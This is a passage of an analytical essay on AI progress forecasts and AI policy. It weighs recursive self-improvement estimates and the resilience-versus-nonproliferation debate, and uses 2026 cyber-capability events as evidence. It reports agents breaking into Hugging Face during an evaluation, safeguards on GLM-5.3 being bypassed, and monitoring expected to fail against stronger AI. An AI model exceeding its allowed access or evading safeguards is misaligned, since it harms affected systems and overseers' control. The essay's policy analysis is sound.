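| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 41, 55, 74, 100 | Ever slower progress |
| 1 | The same time | 30, 30, 30, 30 | Steady exponential growth |
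| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 27, 24, 22, 19 | No limit after about nine months |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 19, 12, 8, 5 | No limit in under three months |

As software approached the physical limits of the chips, *r* would fall below 1 and the acceleration would end, so progress would not become infinite in nine months. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit lies just above human ability. They estimate that training the largest models already takes about a hundred times as many operations as a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible.

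Even in the top row, where *r* is 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year, roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from all sources, including new chips. So if AI took over AI research without causing an explosion, progress could still be fast for a year or so, starting from systems that could already do a researcher's job.

### How large *r* is

Forecasters can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. Epoch AI did this for image recognition, using the number of publishing researchers to measure effort, and estimated 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic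 problems. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate 4 for algorithms in general, dividing 28% yearly improvement by 7% yearly growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.

They then raise their estimate, because the image-recognition figure leaves out both techniques that developers apply after training and improvements that let AI do new things. Including the first might double *r*, and including the second might double it again. Their best guess is between about 1 and 4, with high uncertainty.

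That margin is small, because the outcome changes at exactly 1 and the range for image recognition, which they consider the most relevant of these fields, extends below 1. The upward adjustments are reasonable but are judgements. The estimate for image recognition also covers the cost of training a model, whereas the feedback loop depends partly on the cost of running one.

A more serious problem is that all these estimates come from years in which computing power grew quickly. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If much of the progress attributed to extra researchers came from extra chips, *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips, perhaps below 1. A company could have a million AI researchers and too few chips to run their experiments.

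Eth and Davidson have several replies. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment began, choose more informative experiments and stop each one when the result was clear. They could also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Or they could focus on methods that need fewer chips, such as better prompts and tools. Training each new generation of models would still take months at first, though more efficient methods could shorten that too.

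The GPT-4 example is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI predicted how a design it had already chosen would behave at a larger scale, whereas a researcher needs to know which new design will work. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that useful experiments may have to grow with the best models, which would reduce the savings.

### Why Erdil and Barnett expect the economy to come first

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, and Matthew Barnett give this objection much more weight. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they accept that a software explosion would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input. But they think progress also needs data from experiments, and they note that, of the fields Epoch studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress.

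How much a limit on experiments would slow AI research depends on how easily researchers can substitute for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, a shortage of one input limits output no matter how much there is of the other. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. As an illustration, if the same figure held for AI research, and researchers and experiments started with equal weight, even an unlimited supply of researchers would make research only about five times faster. Erdil and Barnett conclude that explosive progress would end before software had become ten times more efficient.

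But manufacturing is a weak guide to AI research, and they admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. A fivefold speed-up would also be dramatic, even if it fell well short of the AI 2027 scenario.

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) adds that many important software innovations seem to work only at large scale, so small experiments would miss them. He gives about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress will become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles. He calls his arguments "not very strong".

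Erdil and Barnett still expect AI to transform the economy, but by automating ordinary work, because most spending goes there. American employers spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on labour for research and development, and Erdil and Barnett calculate that research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. An economy in which AI did most jobs could reinvest its output in chips, factories and more AI, and could then grow at least ten times faster than today.

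Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Erdil and Barnett expect AI to spread widely before its most dramatic effects, and they expect people to notice because many will lose their jobs along the way. But Narayanan and Kapoor see diffusion as a reason to expect gradual growth, while Erdil and Barnett think it will supply the money and chips for explosive growth. Accepting the diffusion lag therefore doesn't settle whether growth will stay gradual once AI has spread.

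Erdil's median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years. He started from the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, and asked when it would match the roughly $20 trillion a year that the world pays for work people can do remotely. That would take seven or eight years if revenue kept growing at its average rate. But he expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and gave full automation within ten years only a 30% chance. A separate calculation of when the world could afford enough chips to match all human brains also pointed to about 20 years. Both calculations give dates within the "decades" of Narayanan and Kapoor, though neither relies on the history of electricity.

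Epoch AI has also built a simulation, *GATE* (2025), which links computing power to the automation of work, and automation to investment and growth. It includes adjustment costs, which slow the economy's response, and lets users set the assumptions. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both *GATE* and an earlier takeoff model by Davidson split AI research into many tasks and calculate how automating them would bring advanced AI sooner. Both groups therefore take the feedback loop seriously and differ mainly over how soon something else would limit it.

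Even broad automation need not cause explosive growth. The economists Jones and Tonetti modelled an economy that gradually automates the production of both goods and ideas. In their model, growth accelerates, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher by 2060, because the tasks that people still perform are weak links that limit total output. This result is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, although it depends on people continuing to do some essential tasks for decades.

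Erdil and Barnett's claim about the *order* of events is harder to defend. They argue that AI able to do all of a researcher's job could already do most other jobs, and they point out that only six of 14 typical tasks of a medical scientist need abstract reasoning alone. But AI researchers don't handle toxic materials or tissue samples, as medical scientists do. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, gives other reasons to expect early automation of AI research. AI researchers earn high salaries, few rules require a human to do the work, and the companies building AI know this job better than any other. Research also tolerates errors better than surgery does, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. These are Narayanan and Kapoor's own conditions for fast adoption, so by their reasoning AI research should be among the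 first kinds of skilled work to change.

### What the two sides agreed in 2025

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in *Asterisk* with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* says that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, because people will move to other tasks as AI takes over some of theirs. It says the same of AI research, where automating one part of the process makes another part the bottleneck, so research speeds up but "not dramatically so".

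They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if developers built and deployed it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view would then have failed or stopped being useful, which is a clearer commitment than any in the original essay. They do not expect this to happen, because they think strong AGI has to develop through a feedback loop with the real world and cannot be built in a laboratory. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

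When Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland published their AI 2027 scenario, their median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031 respectively. Seven months later, they had moved these back to 2030, 2033 and 2035, partly because of events and partly because they had improved their model.

When they wrote the statement, both sides thought that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI still unable to discover new science independently. They also thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might outscore the best human experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

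AI 2027 treats some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that high scores carry over to real work. Their doubt applies less to measuring whether a change makes a model more accurate, which a program can do, than to deciding which of many possible changes are worth the computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a lack of real-world data to hold back self-improvement, which is similar to Erdil's objection.

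### What remains to be measured

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they hardly discussed recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) list the prospects for recursive self-improvement first among the subjects on which society needs evidence, along with the pace of diffusion and the bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and their effects. They have founded a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of social transformation, and they reject the belief that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks. That argument concerns the wider economy and does not settle how much faster AI research itself could become.

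Faster progress alone would not confirm Forethought's model, because better ideas from people or more computing power could also produce it. Testing the model would require knowing how much of the progress came from AI systems doing research, and whether it would have continued with a fixed stock of chips.

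## The case for resilience over restricting access to AI

Nobody has yet measured how far AI research could speed up on its own, so governments have to make policy without knowing whose forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work, because some policies that reduce the risks under one forecast increase them under the other. Keeping powerful AI inside a few closely watched companies might help contain superintelligence if it is near, but if AI is a normal technology, the policy would give those companies more power over everyone else, one of the harms that worry Narayanan and Kapoor most.

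In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor ask AI policymakers to aim for robustness, which means preferring measures that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They reject the common method of multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and choosing the policy with the highest total, partly because they distrust estimates of AI risk and partly because nobody can be sure whether a given restriction would reduce the danger or add to it. They also think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By that standard, paying for research on defences needs less justification than requiring a licence to build a model.

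"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that governments should concentrate on resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit damage, including damage nobody has foreseen. Precaution requires regulators to identify a risk before anyone uses the product, which is difficult for AI. Liability applies after the harm, when it may be hard to prove what caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the possible resilience measures into four groups.

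| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Protecting society's foundations | A free press, fair labour markets |
| Building knowledge and capacity | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government |
| Defences that help whatever AI becomes | Early warning systems, reporting of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers, help for defenders who adopt AI |
| Defences that help if AI is normal | Open release of models, more competition, several regulators instead of one |

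They call the measures in the first three rows "no regret" policies. Those in the last row could be dangerous if superintelligence were near. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy and alter the model, and nobody can withdraw it. More competition would mean more companies able to build a dangerous system, and if there were several regulators, perhaps none could stop them all on its own.

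Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this danger but still recommend that governments pursue these measures cautiously and prepare to change course. This advice is hard to reconcile with robustness because, although a government can merge its regulators later, it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Their support for open models therefore depends on their forecast that superintelligence is not close and their belief that restricting access would fail anyway.

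### Why they oppose nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Governments could restrict chip exports, require licences to build models, or ban the release of model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor think these limits would be very hard to enforce. Many organisations have published the code, data and methods behind capable models, training keeps getting cheaper, and criminals can ignore a licensing rule. A government that wanted to keep AI scarce would need increasingly intrusive controls.

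"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that restricting access to AI would make society more fragile. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in one AI model could do similar damage if thousands of products depended on it. A country that relied on restricting access would be badly prepared if someone stole a model's weights. The restrictions would also mean that only the employees of a few companies had enough access to the best models to study their safety.

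"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that most defences against misuse work better outside the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief collecting passwords, but an email filter can catch the fraud whether or not AI wrote it. For biological weapons, the paper favours screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting dangerous materials, which an attacker needs with or without AI.

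### Thompson's objection

The case for resilience does not depend on diffusion lag, as Narayanan and Kapoor said in May 2026 in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. An attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to retrain its staff or redesign its work, so the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. A forecaster can accept every estimate of diffusion lag based on the adoption of electricity and still expect serious harm soon.

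Diffusion lag may increase the danger from misuse, because slow adoption by defenders gives attackers time. A criminal group can use a new model on the day it comes out. The defenders include schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which Narayanan and Kapoor list as poorly protected, and these are the kinds of institution they expect to adopt AI slowly. Their argument that slow diffusion gives society time to adapt is about jobs and accidents, not misuse.

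The May essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised "AI as Normal Technology" as one of the best pieces of writing on AI and accepted much of its economic case. More than three years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But he considers AI's risks abnormal, because models can develop dangerous abilities that their developers did not expect. He thinks this could justify "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

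Narayanan and Kapoor answer that three features make an intervention extraordinary:

- It responds to predicted harm, not harm that has already occurred.
- It restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency order.

Narayanan and Kapoor want stronger justification for interventions that have more of these features. They do not object to every restriction. They consider export controls on chips modest and think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

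"AI as Normal Technology" relies mainly on historical evidence. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military force, and it was feasible only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. According to the paper, AI has no equivalent constraint. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. After it gave up those restrictions, encryption became the basis of online banking. Automated tools for finding software flaws have also outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders benefited most because they had better access to their own systems.

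Both software examples are favourable cases for resilience. Encryption mainly protects people, so releasing it was unlikely to help attackers more than everyone else. The older tools for finding flaws generally left a skilled person to turn a flaw into a working attack. A model that can do both removes the need for that person.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have done little to build resilience. Building it requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and many local bodies to act, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by order. This weakens their case. They reject nonproliferation partly because governments could not carry it out, so they have to judge resilience by the same standard. They answer that better policymaking, though difficult, would also help with every later technology.

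In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) gives governments a more selfish reason to build resilience. Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become routine because companies are adding unpredictable systems to infrastructure that is already complex and tightly connected. These accidents would reduce what a country gains from AI, so a country that adopted AI later but recovered from failures better could end up ahead of one that adopted it first.

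### The case for restricting access

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also start from the balance between attack and defence, but reach the opposite conclusion about the worst risks. They would let a technology spread freely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They think AI favours attackers in biology and critical infrastructure. Developing a treatment takes much longer than releasing a pathogen, which spreads by itself. Power and water systems can run for years or decades on software with known flaws, because operators cannot interrupt the service or because the company that wrote the software has closed. Hendrycks et al. accept that frequently updated software, such as Google's Chrome browser, is easier to defend.

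Their restrictions target terrorists and small rogue states. They think keeping AI secrets from a superpower such as China would be impractical, and that trying would drive away many of the researchers American companies depend on. Under their proposal, governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, and companies would guard their weights and check the identity of customers who want access to dangerous capabilities. Countries would also agree never to release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

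They answer the claim that AI has no physical bottleneck by pointing to chips, since computing power largely determines how capable a model is. But chips limit training a model much more than using it afterward. According to Epoch AI's research summary *Open-weight models*, models that run on consumer hardware match the leading models' performance within a year or less. If one developer anywhere publishes dangerous weights, tracking chips will do little to stop people from using them. The agreement on virology models is therefore the essential part of the plan, and it would need China's support.

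The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, is more concerned about AI systems that act against people on their own. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, it agrees that monitoring and other controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they buy time. It expects them to fail against far more capable AI, and illustrates this with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides adversaries into Mossad (Israel's intelligence service) and everyone else, and says a good password will stop anyone except Mossad, which will get what it wants whatever you do.

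Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations would discover a badly behaved system long before that point, because they give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. They consider deception by AI an engineering problem and think better AI will also help to detect it. Their argument is reasonable if capabilities grow slowly enough for people to test each system before a much stronger one replaces it. In a fast takeoff there might be no time for that, so this part of the safety case depends on the speed of progress, unlike the part about criminals.

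### What a head start bought in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a test of restricted access. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, through its Project Glasswing programme, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

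Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the time to fix 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. It found 271 of them in a single round of testing with Mythos, The Next Web reported in *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla's engineers credit their own improved methods of directing AI models as well as the models themselves.

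The head start lasted about five months. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with similar skills, and planned to publish the weights. It delayed the release by two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Vonk, *Open weights, no brakes*, 2026).

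Other measurements give a similar delay. Barry's October 2026 Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older open models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put their lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. These results roughly support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in May that restrictions could gain a few months at most.

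A head start of a few months can still protect a system if its owner can find a flaw, fix it and install the fix before attackers get an equally good model. Mozilla could do much of this within weeks, but a water company whose software has gone without updates for ten years would gain little from a delay of six months or even two years. Each new closed model also gives defenders another head start, for as long as open models stay behind.

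Even Firefox had a problem with the last step, delivering fixes to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack six recent versions of the browser from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered. Shortening the delay between publication and delivery is a resilience measure that would also help against human attackers.

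The same events also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that training a model to refuse harmful requests will always be a weak defence. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, and attackers could use better techniques. Still, the comparison suggests that refusals can stop some misuse when a company controls access to its model. With open weights, users can remove the safeguards altogether.

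Project Glasswing also shows that restriction and resilience can work together. Anthropic limited who could use its model, and defenders used the delay to repair their software. Such limits are nonproliferation by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. They accept that these limits may help in the short run, and they call Glasswing important but insufficient. The limit also avoided most of what they dislike about extraordinary government action, because a company imposed it on its own product.

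Governments were slower to prepare. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Risky Business, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that nobody could now keep these capabilities from malicious users. Yet Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that infighting in Washington was holding up preparations. In October, companies disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that emergency responders struggled to keep up. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) saw the strain as a sign that the system was working, because more people were repairing software. It is too early to tell whether they are repairing it faster than attackers can find new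 flaws.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, not development. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated that evaluation the following month. The harm came from a developer's own testing, so policies that cover only deployed products would not have applied.

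### Measures both camps support

In their joint statement for Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and three AI 2027 co-authors agree on several policies despite their different forecasts. They want companies to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to test AI systems during and after training, which would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face. They also support stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and more technical expertise in government.

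The AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" authors both think that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making. They agree that developers have not solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. The AI 2027 authors put more weight on solving alignment before strong AGI arrives.

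The two groups also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders need to learn to use it. They consider rapid self-improvement inside AI companies dangerous if it happens in secret, and they want governments to watch for it. Their shared list does not include open release of powerful models or competition among regulators. In May 2026, six months after the joint statement, they wrote that they had not yet seen concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers.
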